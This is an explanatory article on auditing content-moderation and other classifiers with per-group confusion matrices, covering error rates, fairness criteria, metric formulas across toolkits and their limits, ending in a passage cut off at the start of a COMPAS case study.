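# Auditing a classifier with confusion matrices for each demographic group

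## The confusion matrix and what overall accuracy leaves out

A confusion matrix is a table of counts that compares a classifier's decisions with the correct answers. Early machine-learning researchers adopted it from studies of human perception, where it recorded which things people mistook for others. To audit a classifier for its effect on different demographic groups, an auditor builds a matrix for each group and checks whether the same mistakes are equally common in each. Most of the examples here come from content moderation, where a program flags posts that break the rules.

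A classifier is a program that assigns each text to a class, in this case "flag" or "pass". It usually gives the text a score between 0 and 1 and flags it if the score is at or above a threshold. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses the example of a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter flags both emails. With a threshold of 0.95, it flags only the first. A higher threshold produces fewer correct and incorrect flags, so the filter flags fewer legitimate emails but lets more spam through.

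A flag counts as a mistake when it disagrees with the text's label, which is normally a human judgement that the text is harmful or harmless. Developers train the classifier on one set of labelled texts and measure it on another, the test set, because a classifier can do well on texts it has already seen without having learned anything general. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained a model on 20,000 reader comments from news websites and tested it on 4,000 others. Their source data gave each comment a toxicity score, and they counted comments scoring 0.5 or higher as toxic. The labels therefore also depend on the choice of cut-off, and any errors in them carry over into the matrix.

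### The four cells and the rates

Suppose a test set has 1,000 posts from group A, 200 of them labeled harmful. The filter flags 120 of the harmful posts (true positives) and passes the other 80 (false negatives). It flags 20 of the 800 harmless posts (false positives) and passes the other 780 (true negatives). "Positive" means only that the filter flagged the post. Group B also has 1,000 posts, 200 of them labeled harmful, but its four counts are different.

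| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, harmful | 120 (true positives, TP) | 80 (false negatives, FN) |
| Group A, harmless | 20 (false positives, FP) | 780 (true negatives, TN) |
| Group B, harmful | 180 (TP) | 20 (FN) |
| Group B, harmless | 80 (FP) | 720 (TN) |

Here the rows are the labelled class and the columns are the predicted class. Google's page uses the opposite layout, and both are common, so it helps to check the axes before reading a matrix.

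Groups are rarely the same size, so an auditor converts the counts into rates, which have different denominators. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless posts that the filter flags. For group A, that is 20 out of 800, or 2.5%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful posts that the filter passes, which for group A is 80 out of 200, or 40%. The true positive rate (TPR), which many papers call recall, is one minus the FNR. The denominator for all three is a row total. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, so its denominator is a column total. For group A, it is 120 out of 140, or about 86%. The denominator for the last two rates is the number of posts in the group. The flag rate is the share that the filter flags (14% for A), and the base rate is the share with a harmful label (20%).

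The same mistakes can look large or small depending on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the precision of the company's removals above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was an error. The report adds that the company wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 pieces of content. Both figures are based on the same errors, but the second divides them by everything people posted, nearly all of which was harmless. People posted hundreds of billions of times in the quarter, and a rate of 0.05% would mean 50 million wrong removals for every 100 billion posts. Precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

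These precision figures cover only the flagged column of the matrix. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers relabel a sample of the content the company has acted on. Calculating the FNR also requires labels for posts that stayed up, which this sample does not include.

### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, and people tend to ask for it first. The European Commission notes that the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. In the example, the filter gets 900 of 1,000 posts right in each group.

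| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| FPR | FP / (FP + TN) | 2.5% | 10% | 6.25% |
| FNR | FN / (FN + TP) | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| TPR | TP / (FN + TP) | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 85.7% | 69.2% | 75% |
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / all | 14% | 26% | 20% |
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all | 20% | 20% | 20% |

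The filter is 90% accurate overall and within each group, but it makes different errors on the two groups. It is four times as likely to flag a harmless post from B as one from A, and four times as likely to miss a harmful post from A as one from B. Someone who checks only accuracy, even by group, may well miss this difference. The difference is also lost in the pooled error rates, because the false positive rate of 6.25% and the false negative rate of 25% match neither group's rates.

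The arithmetic behind this is short. With *b* for the base rate,

accuracy = 1 − [*b* × FNR + (1 − *b*) × FPR].

For group A, the bracketed sum is 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.08 + 0.02. For group B, it is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.02 + 0.08. Each group has 100 errors, and accuracy depends only on that total, even though group A has 80 errors of the first kind and 20 of the second while group B has the reverse.

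A difference like this can arise even when both groups have the same threshold. If the classifier generally gives posts from one group lower scores, a shared threshold is in effect stricter for the other group. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) found roughly this in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, when they ran a multilingual toxicity classifier on hate-speech test cases in eleven languages. Its typical score for a harmless case was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At the default threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged 42% of the harmless French cases and 58% of the Portuguese ones, while it missed 54% of the implicit hate (hateful statements without slurs or insults) in French and 25% in Portuguese. The harmless cases were deliberate look-alikes of hate, so they were flagged far more often than ordinary posts would be. As with groups A and B, the group with more harmless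 posts flagged had less hate missed.

Pooled accuracy is even more misleading when groups differ in size. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) imagine a test set with 90 data points from one group and 10 from another. A system that is right about everyone in the large group and wrong about everyone in the small one has an overall accuracy of 90%. Accuracy by group would at least expose that failure. In *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness in Law Enforcement*, Alsayed (2026) reports a less extreme case with real data, in which a classifier had an overall accuracy of 75% but a false negative rate that ranged from 11% in one age group to 50% in another.

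### When most posts are harmless

Accuracy makes a filter look better than it is when harmful posts are rare, because the same formula weights the FNR by the base rate, *b*. The lower the base rate, the less a given FNR reduces accuracy. If 8% of posts are harmful, a filter that flags nothing has an FNR of 100% and an accuracy of 92%.

Dhara and Sheth's test set comes close to that case: 316 of its 4,000 comments were toxic, or 7.9%. Their classifier was 94% accurate, but labeling every comment non-toxic would have been 92% accurate. The full matrix has 196 true positives, 120 false negatives, 118 false positives and 3,566 true negatives, so the classifier missed 38% of the toxic comments.

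Dhara and Sheth print this matrix, but I think they misread it. Because the false positives and false negatives are almost equal in number, they infer that the model leans toward neither over-flagging nor under-detection. But the 118 false positives come out of 3,684 harmless comments, an FPR of 3.2%, while the 120 false negatives come out of only 316 toxic ones, a miss rate of 38.0%. Near-equal counts mean only that the model flagged about as many comments (314) as were toxic. The pooled matrix for groups A and B has exactly 100 errors of each kind, yet that filter misses a quarter of the harmful posts and flags one in sixteen of the harmless ones.

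Some kinds of harmful content can be much rarer than 8% on large platforms. Meta put the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07 to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. At a base rate that low, a filter that never flagged anything would be more than 99.9% accurate.

### What each error costs

The two errors need separate rates because they harm different people. A false positive harms the person whose permitted post is removed. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms in the EU, describes one such case in its *Transparency Report* (2026). Facebook took down a Czech photographer's artistic nude even though the picture was blurred as the rules require. The photographer filed a dispute in December 2025, and Meta restored the photo in March 2026. The report adds that people can lose contact with friends, their stored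 memories or a source of income when a platform suspends their whole account.

A false negative leaves the target of an abusive comment exposed. In one Appeals Centre case reported by Euronews (2026), Instagram left up comments comparing Black players to monkeys after a Champions League football match. Such a mistake harms the players and everyone else the insult is aimed at, but not the person who posted it.

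Disputes of this kind show that both errors happen, but they give poor estimates of how often. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 52% of the removals it reviewed and in 63% of the cases where content had stayed up. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally. People mostly contest decisions they believe are wrong, so these percentages will be well above the error rates for all posts. Estimating an FPR or FNR requires a labelled sample of posts chosen regardless of whether anyone complained about the decision.

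### The steps of an audit

In an audit with per-group matrices, the auditor first chooses the groups and splits the test set by group, then counts the four cells of each group's matrix, computes the rates, compares them across groups, and finally tests whether the difference could be due to chance. Barocas and colleagues call this procedure a disaggregated evaluation. They avoid the word "audit" because in other industries it means an official examination of procedures and documents as well as outputs, but much of the literature still uses it.

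The auditor has to decide whether to group posts by who wrote them or by whom they are about, because the choice changes what the error rates mean. If A and B are groups of authors, group B's FPR of 10% means that the classifier wrongly flags 10% of the acceptable posts B's members write. If they are the groups that the posts discuss, group A's FNR of 40% means that the classifier misses 40% of attacks on A. The auditor also has to decide how finely to divide the groups. Barocas and colleagues point to the Gender Shades study, which found that commercial gender classifiers had higher error rates for women with darker skin than for women overall or for darker-skinned people overall. Separate audits by sex and by skin tone would have understated the problem.

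Splitting the test set by group is easy if it records group membership and has enough texts from each group, but often it doesn't. Women with darker skin made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the two existing face datasets that Gender Shades examined, and the researchers built their own. Counting the results for each group is easier, provided that the auditor states the threshold and uses the same one for every group, unless the deployed system uses several.

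An audit needs both the false positive rate and the false negative rate. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that builds safety systems, also tested a simple keyword list. It flagged just 4.3% of the harmless cases in Arabic, against 53% in English, because it matched very little Arabic text. It also missed every implicitly hateful Arabic case, so anyone who looked only at false positives would have wrongly concluded that Arabic speakers were treated well.

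A disparity between groups can look small as a difference but large as a ratio. Barocas and colleagues give the example of an FNR of 0.01 for women and 0.1 for non-binary people, which is a gap of only 9 percentage points but a tenfold difference in risk. Reporting successes rather than failures can also make a disparity look smaller. *PersonaHate* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, on hate speech about different identities and found a TPR of 85.1% for religion and 73.0% for sexuality. The corresponding miss rates are 15% and 27%, so the classifier missed hate speech about sexuality almost twice as often. Fairness criteria differ on which rates should be equal.

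The last step is to test the difference, since two groups will almost never have identical rates even if the classifier treats them identically. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), which compares moderation across languages rather than demographic groups, counts a gap as a finding only if it passes a significance test. The gap between groups A and B would pass easily, because 80 misses against 20, out of 200 harmful posts each, is far more than chance would plausibly produce. With ten harmful posts in each group, the same rates would mean 4 misses against 1, and an auditor could conclude very little.

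## The fairness criteria that a per-group matrix can test

A fairness criterion for a classifier requires some rate to be the same in every group. Groups A and B differ on almost every rate in their matrices, so whether the filter passes depends on which criterion the auditor chooses.

Researchers usually write the criteria as conditional probabilities. Let *Y* be the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), *Ŷ* the decision (1 for flag, 0 for pass) and *G* the group. Then P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = A) is the probability that the filter flags a post, given that the post is harmless and belongs to group A. This is A's false positive rate, 2.5%. The conditions after the bar determine which posts the denominator counts. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) sort the criteria into families by these conditions in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*. "Independence"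 criteria condition on the group alone, "separation" criteria on the group and the label, and "sufficiency" criteria on the group and the decision.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity, the best-known separation criteria. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) wrote equalized odds and the older idea of demographic parity in a common form. Fairlearn, an open-source library for fairness audits, uses that paper's definitions of both in *Common fairness metrics*, part of its user guide.

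### Equal flag rates

Demographic parity requires the same flag rate in every group:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = A) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = B).

The filter flags 14% of posts from A and 26% of posts from B, so it fails demographic parity. If A and B are groups of authors, this criterion protects each group from losing a larger share of its posts than the other, whatever the reason. It is also the only main criterion that ignores the labels, so Grazioso and colleagues consider it suitable where labels are missing or unreliable.

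Because demographic parity ignores the labels, a classifier can satisfy it and still have higher error rates for one group. Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work by Dwork and others, object that a lender could accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, and still satisfy demographic parity as long as the percentages match. The same thing can happen in moderation. A group C could have 1,000 posts, 200 of them harmful, of which the filter flags 80 harmful posts and 60 harmless ones. C's flag rate is then 14%, the same as A's, so demographic parity holds between them. But the filter misses 60% of C's harmful posts against 40% of A's, and it flags 7.5% of C's harmless posts against 2.5% of A's.

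Their other objection is that demographic parity rules out a perfect classifier whenever base rates differ. If 10% of one group's posts and 30% of another's are harmful, a filter that makes no mistakes will flag 10% and 30%.

A variant, conditional demographic parity, compares flag rates only among posts that share some legitimate characteristic *S*, such as the forum they appear in:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = A) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = B) for every *s*.

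If members of B post mostly in a forum with stricter rules, B will have a higher flag rate even if the filter treats the two groups alike within each forum. Fairlearn gives the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. Men had a higher acceptance rate overall, but women applied more often to competitive departments. Of 85 departments, four showed a bias against women and six showed a bias against men. Grazioso and colleagues warn that choosing an *S* that stands in for the group can hide a real disparity, as would happen in the forum example if nearly everyone in the strict forum belonged to B.

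### Equal error rates

Equalized odds adds the label to the condition:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = A) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = B) for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1.

With *y* = 1 this means equal true positive rates, and with *y* = 0 equal false positive rates. The filter meets neither condition, with TPRs of 60% and 90% and FPRs of 2.5% and 10%. Unlike demographic parity, equalized odds allows the flag rates to differ as long as the difference comes from the labels. A perfect classifier always satisfies it. That is an advantage if the labels are right, but if they are biased, a classifier that reproduces the bias exactly also passes.

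Equal opportunity applies the condition only for *y* = 1, so it requires only equal TPRs. The name makes sense in the setting Hardt and colleagues had in mind, where *Y* = 1 is the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan. People who would repay should have the same chance of getting the loan, whatever their group. The name fits moderation less well, because *Y* = 1 means the post is harmful and a flag doesn't benefit its author.

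So the auditor has to ask who benefits from a correct decision. If A and B are the groups that posts attack, equal TPRs keep the original sense of equal opportunity, because an attack on either group has the same chance of removal. If A and B are groups of authors, the people who deserve the good outcome are those who wrote harmless posts, so the corresponding requirement is equal FPRs, which Grazioso and colleagues list as predictive equality. An audit of authors that reports "equal opportunity" from the TPRs alone will miss wrongful removals.

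Fairlearn suggests equal opportunity when false positives do much less harm than false negatives, and equalized odds when both matter about equally. In content moderation, both errors harm people, which favours testing the true positive and false positive rates together.

### Equal precision

Predictive parity puts the decision after the bar and the label in front of it:

P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *G* = A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *G* = B).

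Predictive parity requires equal precision across groups. The filter fails this test too, with precision of 85.7% for A and 69.2% for B, so about 14% of the flags on A's posts are wrong, compared with about 31% of those on B's. Predictive parity matters most to people who act on a flag without knowing the true label, such as a reviewer with a queue of flagged posts. Here, the reviewer should trust a flag on a post from B less than one on a post from A.

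Predictive parity and equal FPRs both depend on false positives, but predictive parity considers them as a share of flags, and the FPR is their share of harmless posts. The 80 wrongful flags in B are 31% of its flags and 10% of its harmless posts. An author of harmless posts will care more about the 10%. Grazioso and colleagues describe separation as the viewpoint of the person under evaluation and sufficiency as the viewpoint of the decision maker.

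Precision covers only the flagged column. Full sufficiency also requires that passed posts be equally likely to be harmless in each group, but 90.7% of passed posts are harmless in A (780 of 860), against 97.3% in B (720 of 740). So although flags are more reliable in A, passes are more reliable in B.

The order of label and decision also matters when training a classifier. Agarwal and colleagues' method for training classifiers under fairness constraints works for demographic parity, equalized odds and several other criteria. It can't handle predictive parity, because the denominator is the set of flagged posts, which changes with the classifier.

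### Equal accuracy and the balance of errors

Equal accuracy requires P(*Ŷ* = *Y* | *G* = A) = P(*Ŷ* = *Y* | *G* = B). The filter is 90% accurate for both groups, and this is the only criterion here that it satisfies. Equal accuracy protects a group from a higher overall error rate, whether the errors are false positives or false negatives. Grazioso and colleagues treat it as separate from the three families.

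Treatment equality requires the ratio of false negatives to false positives to be the same in each group. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) includes it among the kinds of fairness that one can read off a confusion matrix. The ratio is 80 to 20, or 4, for A and 20 to 80, or 0.25, for B.

*Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) calls this criterion "cost ratio parity" and argues that the ratio reflects how a procedure trades one error against the other, which should be the same for everyone. On this reading, the filter operates as if a wrongful flag were four times as bad as a miss for group A, but a quarter as bad for group B. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) objects that Berk and his co-authors never state which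 principle or value the criterion is meant to serve.

There is also a technical difficulty, which is that the ratio depends on the base rate *b*:

FN / FP = (*b* × FNR) / ((1 − *b*) × FPR).

Berk and colleagues show the effect with invented parole data. Of 1,000 women, 500 fail on parole, and of 1,500 men, 1,000 fail. The algorithm has an FNR and an FPR of 40% for both sexes, so equalized odds holds. But it makes 200 errors of each kind for women, and 400 false negatives and 200 false positives for men. The ratio is 1 for women and 2 for men, only because a larger share of men fail. Two groups can also have the same ratio but very different numbers of errors. A group with 8 misses and 2 wrongful flags per 1,000 posts has the same ratio as A, with a tenth of the errors. For these reasons, treatment equality works better as a description of the balance between a filter's two kinds of error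 than as a test on its own.

| Criterion | What must be equal | Group A | Group B | Difference | Lower ÷ higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Flag rate | 14% | 26% | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Equal opportunity | TPR | 60% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Predictive equality | FPR | 2.5% | 10% | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| Equalized odds | TPR and FPR | 60%, 2.5% | 90%, 10% | 0.30 and 0.075 | 0.67 and 0.25 |
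| Predictive parity | Precision | 85.7% | 69.2% | 0.165 | 0.81 |
| Equal accuracy | Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 0 | 1 |
| Treatment equality | FN / FP | 4 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.06 |

A and B have the same base rate, so the filter could fail fewer of these tests than it does. When base rates differ, an imperfect classifier must fail some of them. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) proved this for several of these criteria.

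### From many rates to one number

Exact equality almost never occurs, so auditors report the size of the gap, usually as the difference between the rates or the ratio of the lower to the higher. These measures can rank disparities in opposite orders. Among the error rates, the filter's largest disparity is in the TPR when measured by difference (0.30), but in the FPR when measured by ratio (0.25, meaning one group's rate is four times the other's).

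Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov (2022) point out in *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification* that differences are close to zero for any reasonable classifier when a class is very rare, and that a ratio can become meaninglessly extreme when one of the rates is tiny. They propose instead measuring the share of the population that the classifier treats differently from a common baseline, choosing the baseline that minimizes this share. For A and B, the best baseline is B's treatment of harmful posts and A's treatment of harmless ones. A third of A's harmful posts (0.30 / 0.90) and about 7.7% of B's harmless posts (0.075 / 0.975) then count as treated differently, which is roughly 128 posts out of 2,000, or 6.4%. This figure has a clear meaning, but few audits report it.

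A ratio above 0.8 does not by itself show that a classifier is fair. The cut-off comes from the "four-fifths rule" in US employment regulation, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. According to Fairlearn, the rule has no validity outside that setting. The example of A and B supports this, since the ratio of their flag rates is 0.54, which would fail. But the employment rule concerns a benefit, and in moderation the benefit is having a post stay up. The filter leaves up 86% of A's posts and 74% of B's, a ratio of 0.86, so the same decisions would pass the test.

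With more than two groups, the usual summary is the highest rate minus the lowest, or the lowest divided by the highest. An online tutorial, *Group Fairness Metrics*, computes both for a model trained on invented hiring data. The model selects 22.6% of male, 14.9% of female and 10.8% of non-binary applicants, so the difference is 0.12 and the ratio is 0.48. The tutorial recommends looking at the full set of rates, because the summary doesn't show which groups are furthest apart. The summary also doesn't show where the other groups fall between them.

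Equalized odds has two gaps, TPR and FPR, which must be combined to give a single number. According to Fairlearn's current documentation, `equalized_odds_difference` returns the larger gap by default, which for A and B is 0.30. With `agg='mean'`, it returns their average, (0.30 + 0.075) / 2 = 0.1875. The ratio version similarly returns the smaller of the two ratios by default (0.25) or their mean (about 0.46).

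Other tools have different formulas under similar names.

| Tool and measure | How it combines the gaps | Size for A and B | Size for A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn, equalized odds difference (default) | Larger gap | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Fairlearn, same function with the mean option | Mean of the absolute gaps | 0.1875 | 0.125 |
| IBM, average absolute odds difference | Mean of the absolute gaps | 0.1875 | 0.125 |
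| AIF360, average odds difference | Mean of the signed gaps | 0.1875 | 0.075 |
| Fidelity, average odds | Mean of the signed gaps, with the TPR gap reversed | 0.1125 | 0.125 |

IBM's *Average absolute odds difference metric* (2025) takes absolute values before averaging, while AIF360, another open-source toolkit, keeps the signs. Both methods give a result of the same size when one group has both a higher TPR and a higher FPR, as B does compared with A. But C has a higher FPR and a lower TPR than A, so in AIF360 the two gaps partly cancel, even though both are to C's disadvantage. Fidelity's *About Algorithmic Fairness*, which documents the investment firm's own library, reverses the sign of the TPR term, so the gaps cancel for A and B and add up for A and C. On the same data, the more unequal pair is therefore A and B according to AIF360, but A and C according to Fidelity's library.

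AIF360's signed formula is largest when the filter flags both harmful and harmless posts more readily for one group than for the other, whereas Fidelity's is largest when the filter is better at telling harmful from harmless posts in one group.

When Fairlearn's developers added the mean option, they discussed the cancellation in the thread *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*. One was surprised that AIF360 allows it, since the point of equalized odds is to keep the two rates separate. Another participant worried that even the mean of the absolute values lets a very low FPR make up for a very high FNR, and advised people to report the two rates separately. That advice seems right, and an audit that gives only a single "odds" figure should at least state the formula.

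### Why the parity gap cannot exceed the odds gap

When groups have equal base rates, the demographic parity gap cannot exceed the equalized odds gap, defined as the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate. This is because the difference in selection rates is then a weighted average of the differences in those two rates. Audits often report both gaps side by side, and a reader may conclude from a smaller demographic parity gap that the classifier does better on that criterion, even though no classifier could produce the opposite ordering.

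A flag lands on either a harmful post or a harmless one, so a group's flag rate is

flag rate = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR,

where *p* is its base rate. If A and B have the same *p*, subtracting A's equation from B's gives

flag-rate gap = *p* × (TPR gap) + (1 − *p*) × (FPR gap).

For the example this is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12, which matches 26% minus 14%. The weights *p* and 1 − *p* add up to 1, so the flag-rate gap is a weighted average of the two error-rate gaps. An average can't be larger than the largest thing in it. If the gaps have opposite signs they partly cancel, which only makes the result smaller. Hence

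|flag-rate gap| ≤ larger of |TPR gap| and |FPR gap|.

The right-hand side is the equalized odds gap in Fairlearn's default form. The two sides are equal only when the TPR gap and the FPR gap have the same size and sign, or when every post is harmful or every post is harmless. Otherwise the parity gap is smaller for any classifier, so a parity gap of 0.12 next to an odds gap of 0.30 is no evidence that the filter distributes its flags more fairly than its errors. The result also holds for several groups that share a base rate, because it applies to the pair with the highest and lowest flag rates.

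It does not hold for the mean version. If the TPR gap were 0.10 and the FPR gap 0.30, with *p* = 0.2, the flag-rate gap would be 0.26, which is larger than the mean of 0.20.

The inequality also puts a lower bound on the odds gap. Someone who knows that A and B have equal base rates and flag rates of 14% and 26% can infer, without any labels, that the odds gap is at least 0.12. But a small parity gap doesn't show that the odds gap is small. When harmful posts are rare, *p* is close to zero, so the TPR gap adds almost nothing to the sum. At a base rate of 0.1%, with equal FPRs, a filter that catches 90% of the attacks on one group and 60% of those on another will have flag rates only 0.03 percentage points apart.

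Accuracy follows almost the same equation, with a minus sign:

accuracy gap = *p* × (TPR gap) − (1 − *p*) × (FPR gap).

The two terms cancel for A and B (0.06 − 0.06 = 0). A and C have the same flag rate, but C's accuracy is only 82%. A filter can therefore be equally accurate for two groups while being stricter with one of them, or satisfy demographic parity while judging one group less accurately.

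If base rates differ, the flag-rate gap has an extra term. With *p* now standing for A's base rate, this term is the difference in base rates multiplied by (B's TPR − B's FPR). The parity gap can then exceed the odds gap. For example, a filter with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% in both groups has an odds gap of zero, but if the base rates are 10% and 30%, its flag rates are 18% and 34%. An auditor should check the base rates before comparing the two gaps.

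Sabato and colleagues use the flag-rate equation to study classifiers whose matrices are secret. In one of their examples, a classifier marks 50% of one region as positive when 30% is truly positive, and 70% of an equally large region when 70% is truly positive. If the classifier satisfies equalized odds, both regions have the same TPR and FPR, so the two regions' equations have only one solution, a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 35%. The overall error rate must then be 25%. Without that assumption, it could be as low as 10%.

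### More than two classes

Many moderation systems sort posts into several classes, such as harmless, insult and threat. The matrix then has a row and a column for each, and one TPR and one FPR no longer describe it. Sabato and colleagues extend equalized odds by requiring that

P(*Ŷ* = *k* | *Y* = *j*, *G* = *g*) be the same in every group *g*, for all classes *j* and *k*.

To test this, the auditor divides each count by its row total, so that every row adds up to 1, and compares the groups' matrices cell by cell. The criterion requires these matrices to be identical. With three classes, each matrix has nine cells, six of which can vary freely.

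A weaker criterion compares only the diagonal, which holds the share of each class that the classifier gets right. Putzel and Lee (2022), in *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness*, call this multiclass equality of opportunity. Suppose the test set has 100 threats against each of two groups, and the classifier recognises 60 of them in both. It labels the other 40 as 30 insults and 10 harmless messages for the first group, and as 10 insults and 30 harmless messages for the second. The diagonal entry for threats is the same for both groups, but three times as many threats against the second group are labelled harmless.

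Whether this matters depends on the consequences of each wrong answer. Sabato and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis, where it matters to the patient which wrong diagnosis the doctor gives. Putzel and Lee also define an intermediate "classwise" criterion, which covers both the diagonal and an overall false detection rate for each class. It still lets a group have more errors of one type in exchange for fewer of another. They prefer the cell-by-cell version for a task such as predicting how soon someone will reoffend, because predicting three years when the truth is one is much worse than predicting three when the truth is two.

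Auditors often avoid the larger matrix by merging classes, for example by comparing threats with everything else. In the example above, that would give a TPR of 60% in both groups. Grazioso and colleagues measured the effect of merging on two datasets. In one, they sorted people into three classes by income and education and compared men with women. The largest gap in any cell of the row-normalised matrix was 0.33. When they merged the classes into "low income and low education" and the rest, the equalized odds gap was 0.09. Across their experiments, merging understated disparities by up to 0.4 and occasionally overstated them.

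Part of this shortfall arises because their multi-class figure is the maximum over all cells, and a merged matrix has fewer cells. In the income data, merging around a different class gave the full gap of 0.33. But in their second dataset, on students dropping out of university, no way of merging reached the full gap of 0.61, so trying every split in turn is not a safe substitute for the complete matrix.

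### What a matrix cannot test

A per-group matrix can't test calibration within groups, because it records only a decision and a label for each post, not the score behind the decision. Calibration requires that in every group, about 70% of the posts with a score of 0.7, for example, are harmful. Suppose half of a group's flagged posts have a score of 0.6 and half a score of 0.9, and that 60% of the first half and 90% of the second are harmful. The scores are calibrated and precision is 75%. In another group with the same scores, 75% of each half might be harmful. Precision is again 75%, and the two matrices can be identical, but in the second group the scores of 0.6 are too low and those of 0.9 are too high.

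Calibration does not guarantee equal precision either. If nine in ten of a group's flagged posts score 0.9 and the rest score 0.6, perfectly calibrated scores give a precision of 87%, and a group with a different mix of those scores would have a different precision. *Group Fairness Metrics* states that equal calibration implies equal precision for a binary classifier, but that is true only when the flag itself is the score. To check calibration, the auditor has to group posts by score and count the harmful ones at each level.

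A matrix also describes a single threshold. As the threshold moves, the FPR and the TPR trace a path called the ROC curve. Each group has its own curve, and its matrix gives one point on it. A's point is an FPR of 2.5% and a TPR of 60%, and B's is 10% and 90%. Both points could lie on the same curve, in which case a lower threshold for A would give it B's rates. Or A's curve could run below B's everywhere, in which case the classifier is worse at judging posts from A and no threshold will fix it. Telling these cases apart requires the scores. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the scores satisfy equalized odds, then so does every threshold. The reverse isn't true, because groups with equal rates at 0.5 can have very unequal rates at 0.95.

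Two groups can have equal error rates overall but unequal rates within subgroups. An early version of Chouldechova's paper, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), notes that even if two racial groups have the same overall FPR, their FPRs may differ among defendants with the same number of prior offences. A separate matrix for each subgroup can reveal such differences, if the auditor thinks to build one and has enough data.

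A per-group matrix cannot test individual fairness, which requires a classifier to treat similar individuals similarly. Testing this requires a measure of how similar two posts are. As Grazioso and colleagues note, someone has to supply that measure from outside, and people rarely agree on one. A matrix counts two nearly identical posts with opposite decisions in different cells, without recording that they are similar. One of the standard ways to achieve equalized odds even creates such pairs. When no choice of thresholds gives two groups the same error rates, Hardt and colleagues use two thresholds for a group and decide by a weighted coin flip whenever a score falls between them. This makes the groups' error rates exactly equal, but two people from the same group with the same score can receive different decisions. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) addresses this problem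 in methods of this type.

Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision about a person would have been the same if that person had belonged to another group. Sabato and colleagues note that testing it requires access to the classifier or to individual classified examples. For text, a simple approximation is to replace one group's name with another's and run the classifier again. If, among the harmless posts, the swap turns ten passes into flags and ten flags into passes, the totals don't change, even though the swap changed the outcome for 20 posts.

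Even an auditor who has the scores can't tell from statistics of this kind why a disparity arises. Hardt and colleagues prove this with two lending scenarios. In the first, a lender combines an applicant's financial activity with the applicant's group, or with a stand-in for it such as the languages spoken at home, which looks like profiling. In the second, the lender uses only income, which directly determines the chance of repayment and differs between groups. They choose the numbers so that group, repayment and score have the same joint distribution in both scenarios. Both scores therefore fail equalized odds by the same amount, and any test that uses only those three quantities must produce the same result for both lenders. To distinguish the two, an auditor has to know what the inputs mean and how they affect repayment.

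## Why the criteria cannot all hold when base rates differ

If 20% of one group's posts are harmful and 40% of another's are, a classifier generally cannot have both equal precision and equal error rates across the two groups. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces such conflicts back to research on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. The modern debate started with a tool used in American courts.

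### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and checked who had been arrested again within two years. It treated scores of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. In this report's terms, a high score is a flag and a new arrest is the positive label.

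| | Score 5–10 | Score 1–4 |
|---|---|---|
| Black, rearrested | 1,369 (TP) | 532 (FN) |
| Black, not rearrested | 805 (FP) | 990 (TN) |
| White, rearrested | 505 (TP) | 461 (FN) |
| White, not rearrested | 349 (FP) | 1,139 (TN) |

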